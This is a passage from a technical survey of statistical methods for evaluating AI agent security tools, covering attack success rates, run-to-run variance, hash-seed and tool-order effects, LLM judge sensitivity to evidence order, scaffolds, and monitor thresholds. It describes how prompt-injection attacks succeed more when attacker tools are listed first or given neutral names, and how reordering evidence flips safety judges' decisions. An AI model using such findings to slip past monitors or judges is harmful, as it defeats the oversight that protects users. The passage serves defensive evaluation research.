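| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |

Detecting that a tool halves the attack success rate (ASR) takes more than four times as much testing when the ASR starts at 5% as when it starts at 20%.

The table assumes independent cases and an unpaired test. Pairing lowers the number of cases needed, and clustering raises it. Miller's version of the calculation covers paired comparisons with several runs per case. In one example with plausible but invented inputs, a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

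### When the worst run matters

An average ASR can hide a difference that matters to users. Suppose one agent always resists nine of ten attacks and always follows the tenth, while another follows each of the ten attacks 10% of the time. Both have an ASR of 10%, but only the first has a single weak spot that its developer can find and fix.

The metric pass^k distinguishes the two agents. It is the probability that an agent passes all k independent runs of the same case, averaged over the cases. In a security test, an agent passes a run if the attack fails. The first agent has a pass^k of 90% for every k. The second has 90% for one run, 59% for five and 0.5% for 50.

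Aleksandrov and colleagues apply pass^k to agent security. If c of n runs on a case pass, their estimator is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It equals the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. If four of five runs pass, then pass^1 is 80%, pass^2 is 6/10 or 60%, and pass^3 is 4/10 or 40%. Raising 80% to the third power would give 51%, and on average that shortcut overstates reliability.

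The pass^k estimator needs at least k runs per case. Aleksandrov and colleagues state that they ran each task five times, and they report results up to pass^5. But 1,960 runs over 14 models and 35 tasks come to four runs per model on each task, which is too few to calculate pass^5. Either the number of runs per task or the total must be wrong.

The worst run matters most when one successful attack can do lasting harm. If an attack destroys a company's customer database, the loss is no smaller because the agent resisted 99 other attacks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, but their separate safety score is still based on averages. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4%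 of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the full range of severity alongside the average, as well as how much results vary between runs of each task.

### What repeated runs have shown

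Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and on 26 customer service tasks from tau-bench. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. To measure consistency, they calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

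Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. True consistency is probably slightly lower than measured, because five runs overstate it. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

Given the study's results, evaluators can't assume that one run is enough. The study did not test attacks, however, so it doesn't show that resistance to injections varies as much from run to run.

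Chen and colleagues found much less variation. They ran three models ten times at temperature zero on each of 150 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model answers a request with one or more tool calls. The verdict changed between runs in only one, three and four cases for the three models respectively. The short tasks may explain the difference from the Princeton results. An agent that takes 20 steps has 20 chances to diverge, and an early difference changes what it reads afterwards.

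Chen and colleagues also reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average scores hardly moved, but different cases passed. They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. That comparison is misleading, because it divides the spread of single verdicts by the spread of average scores over 150 cases, and averages naturally vary much less. Their published correlations and standard deviations allow a comparison on one scale:

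| Model | Verdicts that differ between two reruns | Verdicts that differ between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |

Rewording changed more verdicts than a rerun did for two of the three models, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. A plain rerun also doesn't test different seeds or tool orders.

Jin and colleagues ran each of their 155 cases once for the main results, and repeated a 60-case subset three times with an unprotected agent on GPT-5.4. On average 26.3 attacks succeeded, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the three runs must have had 25, 25 and 29 successes. In another experiment, they report 23 successes for the same agent and cases. The agent's attack success rate therefore ranged from 38% to 48% with no deliberate change.

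The 18 successes with written safety guidance fall below this range, so the guidance probably had some effect on these 60 cases. A different agent had 19 successes without a second safety tool, which blocks risky commands, and 20 with it, but a difference of one case is not evidence of an effect in either direction.

AgentCanary has 496 tasks, which gives its overall score a margin of error of about 4 points if the tasks are independent. The margin is wider for subgroups, and can reach 13 points for the 55 tasks that test whether agents make unsafe mistakes without any attacker. Li and colleagues found that agents that avoided harm often hadn't recognised the attack. Such an agent might not avoid the harm next time, so repeated runs are especially useful for these cases.

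### Performance on a benchmark and beyond it

The appropriate width of an interval depends on the claim it supports. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all the items that could have been included.

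If a developer claims only that a filter lowers the attack success rate on AgentDojo, the choice of test cases adds no uncertainty, and enough reruns can make the estimate as precise as the developer wants. If the developer claims that it lowers the rate for similar attacks too, the uncertainty interval must also reflect that the benchmark's designers could have written different cases.

According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, the ordinary standard error gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. A difference between two systems can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. If evaluators report one interval without saying which quantity it describes, readers cannot tell which claim it supports.

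Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each system. A version for safety tools could be

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × T + u + v

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, and T is 1 with the tool and 0 without it. The number b measures the tool's effect, and u and v measure how much easier or harder the user task and the attacker goal, respectively, make the attack. The model treats u and v as random draws from bell-shaped distributions and estimates how widely each varies, so it can handle crossed cases and repeated runs in one analysis.

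In NIST's tests of 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks, mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The mixed models also separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The language models scored about 83% on both questions about tables and questions about logical arguments. On the table questions, their answers were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

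The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. If only a few attacks succeed, these assumptions are hard to test, and a simple Wilson interval may be safer. Also, no statistical model can make a benchmark a random sample of real attacks. "Generalized" performance refers to cases like those in the benchmark, and attackers may do something quite different.

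### More runs or more cases

More cases reduce every part of the uncertainty about wider performance, provided that they are really new. More runs reduce only the part due to randomness within each case. If a benchmark has n independent cases and the evaluator runs each K times, then

SE² = (variance between cases + average variance within a case ÷ K) ÷ n

For Jin and colleagues' 60 cases, the ordinary standard error of a single run is 6.4 points. Judging by the spread between their three runs, randomness within cases contributes about 3.8 points. The choice of cases then contributes 5.1 points, because the squares of the two contributions add up to the square of the total.

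| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cases, one run each | 60 | 6.4 points |
| 60 cases, three runs each | 180 | 5.6 points |
| 60 cases, unlimited runs | unlimited | 5.1 points |
| 120 cases, one run each | 120 | 4.5 points |
| 180 cases, one run each | 180 | 3.7 points |

A spread calculated from three runs is only a rough guide, but the ranking of designs with the same number of runs doesn't depend on it. For estimating average ASR over a wider population, running a new independent case is always at least as informative as rerunning an old one.

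However, new cases are harder to obtain than new runs. Somebody has to write and check each one, and new combinations of old user tasks and attacker goals add less than the table suggests. If the benchmark is fixed, reruns can still help considerably. In one of Miller's examples, running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

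Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for reruns. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between cases. An attack that succeeds in 30% of ordinary runs might never succeed at temperature zero, so a developer could miss it.

A sensible plan is to run every available case once, then repeat a random sample of cases about five times. If verdicts rarely change between runs, the remaining budget should go to new attacker goals. If they often change, it is worth running every case more times until the within-case part of the formula is small compared with the rest.

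Claims about consistency or rare failures need many runs per case, no matter how many cases the benchmark has. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 77% chance of never succeeding in five runs. To save money, a developer can concentrate the repeated runs on the attacker goals that would do the most harm. The developer should report the results of these runs separately, because including them in the average would give those goals extra weight.

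## Run settings that change results

Rerunning a benchmark doesn't show the effect of settings that stay the same in every run. If a harness always lists an agent's tools in the same order, reruns won't show what would have happened with another order. Bounite and Iklassov studied such settings, which they call "content-free state" because the settings have nothing to do with the agent, the attack or the safety tool. Examples are a random seed in the programming language, the order of the listed tools, and the rule for scoring a run that crashed.

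The study distinguishes whether a result is reproducible from whether it is attributable to a safety tool, which evaluators often treat as the same question. A result is reproducible if another run with the same settings gives the same verdicts. It is attributable to the tool only if it is larger than the differences that run settings alone can cause.

### From hash seed to verdict

When Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to the agent's ordinary ones, the harness puts all the tools' names in a Python set, which has no defined order, and then turns the set into a list. The order of the list depends on a number called the hash seed, which Python picks at random each time it starts unless the evaluator fixes it. Some agents favour the first tool on a list, so a different seed can change whether the attack succeeds.

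Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on the benchmark's 400 cases, using servers that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Two runs with the same seed agreed on every case for every agent. With different seeds, the verdicts for Llama 3.1 8B differed on 14.2% of cases on average and 17.0% at most. Its ASR varied by only 5 points over five seeds because many of the changes cancelled out. Gemma 3 27B had the same ASR, 8.2%, under two seeds that disagreed on 7% of the cases.

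The tool order explains all of these changes. The researchers compared verdicts on the same case under two seeds 20,770 times. The verdict changed in 1,313 of the comparisons where the tool order differed, and in none of the 5,439 where the two seeds happened to produce the same order. On InjecAgent, which lists tools in a fixed order, a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

Results can vary even when the seed is fixed. Two copies of the same server with identical options differed on up to 116 of the 397 InjecAgent verdicts, perhaps because they rounded numbers differently. The researchers couldn't isolate the seed's effect for models they could reach only through a commercial service. Even an identical rerun on Agent Security Bench changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The evidence about the seed therefore covers only open models of up to 70 billion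 parameters.

### Why sorting the tools does not help

Listing tools in a fixed order is the obvious fix, but sorting them by name can favour the attacker. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, lists its tools alphabetically for consistency. In Agent Security Bench, however, every attacker tool's name begins with a capital letter and every ordinary tool's name with a lowercase one. Computers normally sort capitals first, so a sorted list starts with the attacker's tool and a reversed list ends with it.

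Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 48.2% with the tools sorted and 29.5% with the order reversed. Two other agents had ASRs between 6 and 7 points higher with sorted tools, and the remaining four changed by at most 2.5 points. The order also changed the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, which was 0.4 points with reversed tools and 12.6 points with sorted ones.

The relevant attack success rate (ASR) depends on the threat model. If attackers can choose where their tool appears, it is the 48.2% figure. If the position is arbitrary, an average over random orders is more informative, and for Llama 3.1 8B that average was 38.1%.

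Tool order matters much less in ordinary use. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reordered a list of 15 tools and found that instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters almost always chose the right tool, regardless of its position. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that reordering tool descriptions had no effect when the request made the right tool clear. An injected instruction competes with the user's request, which may make the choice less clear and tool order more important.

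### Failed runs as a third verdict

Agent Security Bench records each attack as either a success or a failure, so a crashed run counts as a failed attack. Its software opens each conversation with two system messages, a format that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-9B don't accept. In four runs meant to test a protective prompt, the server rejected all 400 requests. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run, although no request had reached a model.

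Partial failures are harder to notice. Mistral Nemo 12B had an ASR of 30.5% without protection and 30.0% with special marks around the user's task, so the marks seemed to make no difference. But the server had rejected 71 of the 400 protected cases, and these failures hid an apparent increase in successful attacks. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the ASR was 30.3% without the marks and 35.6% with them.

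Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", and report how often it occurs. This verdict covers crashes and rejected requests, but not runs in which the agent received the task and chose not to act. Leaving out inconclusive cases can bias a comparison if those cases differ from the rest, so evaluators should also calculate the lowest and highest possible ASR. In the run with 71 rejections, 120 attacks succeeded in the other 329 cases. The ASR over all 400 would be 30.0% if every rejected attack had failed and 47.8% if every one had succeeded.

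### A bound on what the settings can explain

Bounite and Iklassov define the influence of a change in settings as the share of cases whose verdict changes. If y(c, n) is the verdict on case c under settings n, and there are N cases that ran properly, then

I(n, n′) = number of cases with y(c, n) ≠ y(c, n′) ÷ N

Let A be the agent with a safety tool and B the agent without it. The tool's measured effect is Δ = ASR_A − ASR_B. If new settings change the effect to Δ′, then

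|Δ − Δ′| ≤ I_A + I_B

Changing one verdict moves an ASR by 1/N. The ASR of A can therefore move by at most I_A, and the ASR of B by at most I_B. Each moves that far only if all its changed verdicts go in the same direction, so the difference between the two ASRs can move by at most I_A + I_B. If |Δ| > I_A + I_B, no settings that change this many verdicts or fewer can reverse the sign of Δ.

To apply the bound, an evaluator runs both systems under two settings, measures the two influences and adds them to get a margin. The effect counts as attributable only if it exceeds the margin under both settings.

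One of the benchmark's protective prompts repeats the user's task after every tool result. With Llama 3.1 8B, it appeared to cut the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 points under another. Between those seeds, 59 of the 400 verdicts changed without the prompt and 44 changed with it. The margin is therefore (59 + 44) ÷ 400, or 25.8 points, so neither reduction can be attributed to the prompt. If another setting changed as many verdicts and every change made the prompt look worse, the 4.5-point reduction would become an increase of about 21 points.

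The changes between these two seeds mostly cancelled out, but sorting the tools came close to this worst case. When the list was sorted instead of reversed, 93 verdicts changed for the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, 84 of them in the attacker's favour. A developer who wanted a good result could also try several seeds and report the best one, so the test doesn't assume that the settings were random.

### What survived in eighteen comparisons

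Bounite and Iklassov applied the test to three protective prompts on six agents. Five of the eighteen effects passed:

| Protective prompt | Agent | Change in ASR at two seeds (points) | Margin (points) | Stopped attacks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about injections | Mistral Nemo 12B | −26.2 and −25.1 | 6.2 | 69% |
| Warning about injections | Llama 3.1 8B | −23.0 and −21.2 | 20.2 | 35% |
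| Warning about injections | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0 and −8.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Marks around the task | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2 and −8.5 | 5.2 | 58% |
| Marks around the task | Qwen3-8B | +18.0 and +20.5 | 8.0 | (ASR rose) |

The prompt that repeats the task never passed. The result for Llama 3.1 8B in the table depends on which seeds set the margin. If the margin uses the two seeds that disagreed most on the unprotected agent, it rises to 22.5 points. The drop at the second seed is only 21.2 points, so the effect no longer passes.

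Under a less strict version of the test, an effect passes if no mixture of the recorded verdicts, taking each case's verdict from either seed, could reverse it. This requires only half the margin. Six more effects pass, but the seed alone could still reverse seven of the eighteen.

Even an attributable drop in ASR may not mean that the agent became better at recognising attacks. The warning stopped 110 attacks on Mistral Nemo 12B, but in 76 of them the protected agent only wrote a plan and made no tool call, which the benchmark scores as a failed attack. The share of cases in which the agent used any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. Among the cases in which it did use a tool, the ASR fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so the warning probably worked both by stopping the agent from acting and by helping it recognise attacks.

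The marks around the task lowered Qwen3.5-9B's overall attack success rate (ASR) because the agent acted about half as often. It was no safer when it did act, with an ASR of 24.5% without the marks and 26.0% with them. With Qwen3-8B, the same marks made the agent act more often, and its ASR rose. Evaluators can tell whether a setting makes an agent safer or only less active by reporting how often it acts and its ASR when it does.

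The original Agent Security Bench paper reported 39 effects of these three prompts across 13 models, without repeated runs or seeds. Of these effects, 32 were no larger than 5 points, the amount that changing only the seed moved an agent's ASR in the later study. The two studies used different models, so nobody can tell which of the 32 are real.

### LLM judges and the order of evidence

The order of the input also affects language models that judge whether an agent may act. Bounite and Iklassov took 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in tau2-bench conversations. They gave each judge the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and asked it to allow the call, refer it to the user or block it. They then reordered these parts and kept the wording the same.

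Six of the seven judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the calls when the order changed, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most consistent, on 7%. These figures count a call as changed if any of as many as 11 orders led to a different decision. Two random orders led to different decisions on 3% to 47% of the calls, depending on the judge. When the presentation was identical both times, the decisions differed at most 2.8% of the time.

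When the more consistent judges changed a decision, the change was more serious. The three most consistent judges switched only between allowing and blocking a call, while three of the other four mostly switched between allowing it and asking the user. Whoever submits a request to such a judge may also control the order of the evidence. K2-Horizon-375B blocked or asked the user about eight calls in the standard order, but allowed six of them in at least one other order. The 98 calls were not labeled with correct answers, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy.

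### Keyed random orders and their cost

Bounite and Iklassov propose that the evaluator randomise the order of the tools using a key, which is a long random number. For every case, the harness combines the key with each tool's content to compute a code, then sorts the tools by code. The tools' names then no longer give either side an advantage, and anyone with the key can reproduce the order. With a fixed key, changing the hash seed changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents. With the benchmark's own ordering, it had changed between 7 and 59 of the 400 verdicts.

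A different key still changes verdicts, because the agent has to see the tools in some order. For Llama 3.1 8B, two keys disagreed on 13.6% of cases, about as many as two seeds. But evaluators can average over keys. If Ī is the average share of cases on which two keys disagree, and the cases vary independently, the variance of an ASR averaged over K keys is

Var = Ī ÷ (2 × N × K)

With Ī = 13.6% and 400 cases, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points for one key and 0.5 for eight.

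Averaging can also detect small real effects that the worst-case margin misses. The researchers tested the repeated-task prompt again on Llama 3.1 8B under eight new keys, using the same eight for the protected and unprotected agent, and fixed the analysis in advance. The prompt lowered the ASR under every key, by 4.8 points on average. If the prompt had no effect, the probability of all eight differences having the same sign would be 2 ÷ 2⁸, or 0.8%. Correcting for a second comparison in the same experiment doubles this to 1.6%. The effect is very probably real, although the margin test had rejected it.

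Tests with artificial effects of known size confirm that the margin is conservative. The researchers took runs of the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B and, in half of the runs, made randomly chosen cases fail, as if a safety tool had stopped those attacks. The margin test missed even 10-point effects. A randomisation test with six keys per condition detected every 3-point effect. This test checks how often shuffling the "protected" and "unprotected" labels would give an equally large difference. McNemar's test on a single pair of runs detected 29.5% of the 3-point effects.

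A buyer who sees only the runs a developer chose needs the margin, because the developer could have picked favourable settings. Evaluators who draw the keys before the test can use the averaged comparison, and should publish a commitment to the keys so that nobody can suspect them of searching for favourable ones. Bounite and Iklassov drew their keys at random but didn't publish a commitment to them.

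A comparison with eight keys takes 16 runs instead of two, or 8 to 38 hours of GPU time for these agents. The equivalent remedy for LLM judges is to present the evidence in three keyed orders and act only if all three decisions agree. This cut contradictory decisions from 3–47% of calls to at most 2%. It also tripled the number of judge calls and left some requests undecided, for a person to review or the system to deny. The three most consistent judges left 5–11% of requests undecided, and the other four left 38–65%.

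### Tool names and the wording of requests

Tool names can matter as much as order. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* replaced the alarming names of Agent Security Bench's attacker tools with neutral ones, without changing the attack goals or scoring. The attack success rate, counting only attacks in which the agent never refused, rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some Haiku runs failed, so the paper calculated Haiku's increase in three ways: excluding the failed runs, counting them all as failed attacks, and counting them all as successful attacks. The increase stayed between 12.0 and 13.9 percentage points.

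Conversely, on MCPTox, a benchmark in which tool descriptions contain malicious instructions, alarming tool names lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for GPT-5-mini by 11.0 points. Neutral names of the same length and style lowered it by 8.5 points, so the alarming words explain only a small part of the drop. On AgentDojo, giving an alarming name to the ordinary tool that the attack needed changed the ASR by half a point.

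Attackers who supply their own tool can choose its name. For that threat model, the attack success rate with neutral names is closer to the real risk, and the benchmark's original names make agents look safer than they are.

The wording of a request can change whether an agent acts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. For questions about molecules, the models could call a program that supplied the right answer. The accuracy gap between two models typically varied by 17 points across the five wordings, but by only 2 points when the researchers put the program's answer in the prompt, because the models no longer had to decide whether to call it. A safety tool that rewords the prompt could similarly change an agent's ASR by changing how often the agent acts. The effect on molecule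 questions depends on the set-up, since it was no longer detectable when the models used their built-in format for tool calls.

### The scaffold around the model

The scaffold is the program that turns a model into an agent. It controls what the model reads, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases from a simulated bank. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no banking rule and took every required action. Of the four models, qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first, at 93.6%, when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules. Another model's score varied by only 1.9 percentage points across the five scaffolds.

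The reviewer is itself a safety tool, and its measured benefit differed between models. Adding it to the scaffold raised the share of correct cases by 8.3 percentage points for deepseek-v4-flash but did not raise it for gemma-4-31b. A test of whether scaffold effects differ between models gave a p-value of 0.07, so the pattern is suggestive but not established.

Averages can hide large differences between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations of six models, in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. But on a test of whether models flatter users, one scaffold, which divides a question among several copies of the model, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This was partly because the scaffold often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies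 were answering a different kind of question. These were question-and-answer tests, and scaffolds may matter more when agents use tools.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between the four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench changed one model's success rate by up to 27 points. With 15 tasks per combination, that is a difference of four tasks, which is not statistically significant. The paper's stronger result comes from a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold handled errors, removed duplicates and submitted the data. With that scaffold, seven models produced identical data and tied. When the models had to do this work themselves, the share of correct data ranged from 0% to 100%. A scaffold that already blocks most harmful actions could hide the differences between safety tools in the same way.

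The ranking of models can change with the scaffold, and adding test cases doesn't solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks of agents' abilities, each with two or three scaffolds. They measured how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold matched the ranking under another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 or above. A developer who sells a safety tool for one agent can therefore test it in that agent's scaffold alone, but a claim that the tool protects agents in general needs results from several scaffolds.

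## Trade-offs between security, usefulness and cost

A safety tool can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by making the agent do less, as some of the protective prompts on Agent Security Bench did. Every failed attack lowers the ASR, whatever the reason it failed, so a developer who tunes a filter on the ASR alone has a reason to keep making the filter stricter.

### Measures that belong beside the ASR

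Benign utility is measured without attacks, so it can show that a tool stops ordinary tasks, but not the harm done by a detector that aborts a run only when it finds an injection. An attacker who can't steal money could still plant an injection to trigger the detector and stop the agent from paying the user's bills. Utility under attack measures this loss.

The false positive rate helps explain a drop in either kind of utility. An agent may fail because the tool wrongly blocked a call, or for another reason, such as being confused by text that a filter has rewritten. Delay and cost matter because users may switch off a tool that is accurate but slow.

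Few papers report these measures together. Shahriar and colleagues examined 86 papers on threats to agents and found that 66 used ASR or a similar score as their main result. Only 19 of those 66 (29%) also reported utility under the same attack. These papers mostly present attacks, so the figure doesn't show what developers of safety tools report. Of 92 papers that proposed or tested a defence, 18 (20%) measured security, utility, token use and delay. Another 23 covered security and utility, 15 covered security and computing cost, and 36 discussed cost only qualitatively or theoretically.

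*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a similar gap for tools that protect an agent's stored memories. Security researchers test whether these tools stop attacks, while systems researchers measure the resources memory uses without any protection. The paper instead measures how the tools affect ordinary use: the change in accuracy, the extra tokens, and how often a tool wrongly quarantines a memory.

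A tool can also damage the content an agent handles without changing the ASR. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, planted questions in texts that models had to translate, edit or search. A model that answered the planted question had followed the injection. The ASR is the same whether a model translates the question with the rest of the text, as it should, or leaves it out and loses part of the user's text.

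On Llama 3.1 8B, the defences SecAlign and DefensiveTokens both cut the share of planted questions that the model answered from 49% to below 2%. The unprotected model ignored the planted text in 8% of cases, compared with 26% with SecAlign and 54% with DefensiveTokens. In a version with 252 agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never followed the injection but ignored the planted content in 27% to 47% of cases. Ignoring planted content is harmless in a summary, but it would be a serious error when translating a contract, where many sentences look like instructions.

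### Thresholds and operating curves

Many safety tools score how suspicious each action looks and block the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate actions. An operating curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, with one operating point for each possible threshold.

Comparing two tools at their default thresholds can be misleading. Suppose one detects 90% of attacks with 10% false positives and another detects 80% with 2%. The first may still be better at every threshold. For example, it might detect 85% of attacks when set to 2% false positives. Evaluators can find out only by plotting each tool's detection rate against its false positive rate, or by setting both tools to the same false positive rate.

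A common summary of the curve is the area under it, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate action. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* gives the ROC curve for an LLM judge that reviewed each call by an agent on GPT-5.6 Terra. Over 367 decisions, the AUC was 0.63. At its default setting, the judge blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the only malicious one. With one malicious call, an AUC of 0.63 means that the judge rated it more suspicious than about 63% of the legitimate calls, so catching it would have required blocking roughly the other 37%. One more malicious call could have changed the curve completely, so the curve is weak evidence of how well the judge detects attacks. The 6% false positive rate is much more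 reliable because it is based on hundreds of decisions. Shaw recommends that users decide how many false positives they can accept and set the threshold accordingly.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, show how a developer can do this. DreamGuard is a monitor that predicts how risk will develop over an agent's run. For each of n safe runs set aside for calibration, the developers record the highest risk score at any step. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position k as the threshold, where t is the acceptable share of safe runs with a false alarm and

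k = (n + 1) × (1 − t), rounded up

With 99 safe runs and t = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, so about 5% of similar safe runs would trigger an alarm.

Calibrated thresholds work only if later runs resemble the calibration runs. Lin and colleagues calibrated DreamGuard on a benchmark called SafetyDrift and kept the same thresholds for three others. DreamGuard raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs in new SafetyDrift cases, 9.8% and 13.6% on two other benchmarks, and 29.4% on AgentDojo. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate on runs unlike those used for calibration, or recalibrate the tool on their own agent's runs.

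Some tools have no adjustable threshold, so their developers can change the operating point only by retraining. Zheng and colleagues trained their monitor in two ways and tested both versions on AgentDojo. Standard training gave an attack success rate of 0.9% and a benign utility of 85.3%. The figures were 1.2% and 90.7% with a second method, which gives more weight to whichever kind of action the monitor currently judges less accurately. *Heads of Security* (2026) plots whole curves by training a separate model for each point, each at a different learning rate.

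### The Pareto frontier and the DreamGuard results

One tool dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The tools that no other tool dominates form the Pareto frontier. A buyer who cares only about the chosen measures can ignore every tool off the frontier, but must decide which measures matter more to choose between the tools on it.

Lin and colleagues placed seven safety tools in turn on an agent built on GPT-5.1 and ran it on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. The table adds the numbers of cases to their percentages:

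| Safety tool | Unsafe cases handled safely | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 (18.75%) | 49 of 52 (94.23%) |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 of 48 (31.25%) | 47 of 52 (90.38%) |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 (41.67%) | 35 of 52 (67.31%) |
| GuardAgent | 24 of 48 (50.00%) | 40 of 52 (76.92%) |
| PolicyGuard | 24 of 48 (50.00%) | 42 of 52 (80.77%) |
| TRACES | 27 of 48 (56.25%) | 47 of 52 (90.38%) |
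| TS-Guard | 32 of 48 (66.67%) | 47 of 52 (90.38%) |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 (72.92%) | 47 of 52 (90.38%) |

Only DreamGuard and the unprotected agent are on the frontier. DreamGuard dominates the other six tools. The unprotected agent is on the frontier because it completed two more benign tasks than any protected agent.

DreamGuard leads TS-Guard by three cases, and their 95% Wilson intervals largely overlap (59% to 83% for DreamGuard, 53% to 78% for TS-Guard). Their utility is equal at 47 of 52 tasks, but this is also uncertain, with an interval of 79% to 96%. Another sample of cases could easily put TS-Guard on the frontier or move DreamGuard off it.

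Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference when both tools face the same cases. Lin and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 from a paired test. But if DreamGuard handled three more cases safely in a single run, the lowest possible p-value from McNemar's test would be 0.25, and only if every differing verdict favoured DreamGuard. The significant result probably depends on combining the three repeated runs, which use the same 100 cases, so it is weak evidence that DreamGuard would also do better on new cases. DreamGuard's lead on unsafe cases is much clearer against SafePred (15 cases) and GuardAgent (11 cases), and it also completed more benign tasks than they did.

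A frontier shows only the best trade-offs among the tools that somebody has tested. Hermon and colleagues found no model or defence that combined high security with high fidelity, meaning that it rarely ignored content it should have kept. They then trained a SecAlign model to prefer handling planted text correctly over ignoring it. On an editing task that the training hadn't covered, the model ignored the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and followed the injection in 0.7%, down from 1.1%. At least part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the earlier model's training.

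### Base rates and false alarms

Attacks make up nearly half of the DreamGuard test cases but are probably much rarer in most agents' ordinary work. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is an attack, and that a monitor detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate calls. In 100,000 calls, the expected numbers are:

| | Attacks | Legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 |

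Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5%. If q is the share of calls that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

Share of alarms that are real = q × d ÷ [q × d + (1 − q) × f]

If a person needed one minute to check each of the monitor's alarms, finding the 95 attacks would take 35 hours. Detecting every attack would raise the share of real alarms to only 4.8%. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate calls, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

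Demonstrating that a tool very rarely blocks legitimate calls takes more than 3,800 independent cases without a single error, but AgentDojo's user tasks provide only about 400 legitimate calls. Demonstrating a very low attack success rate (ASR) takes just as many error-free cases.

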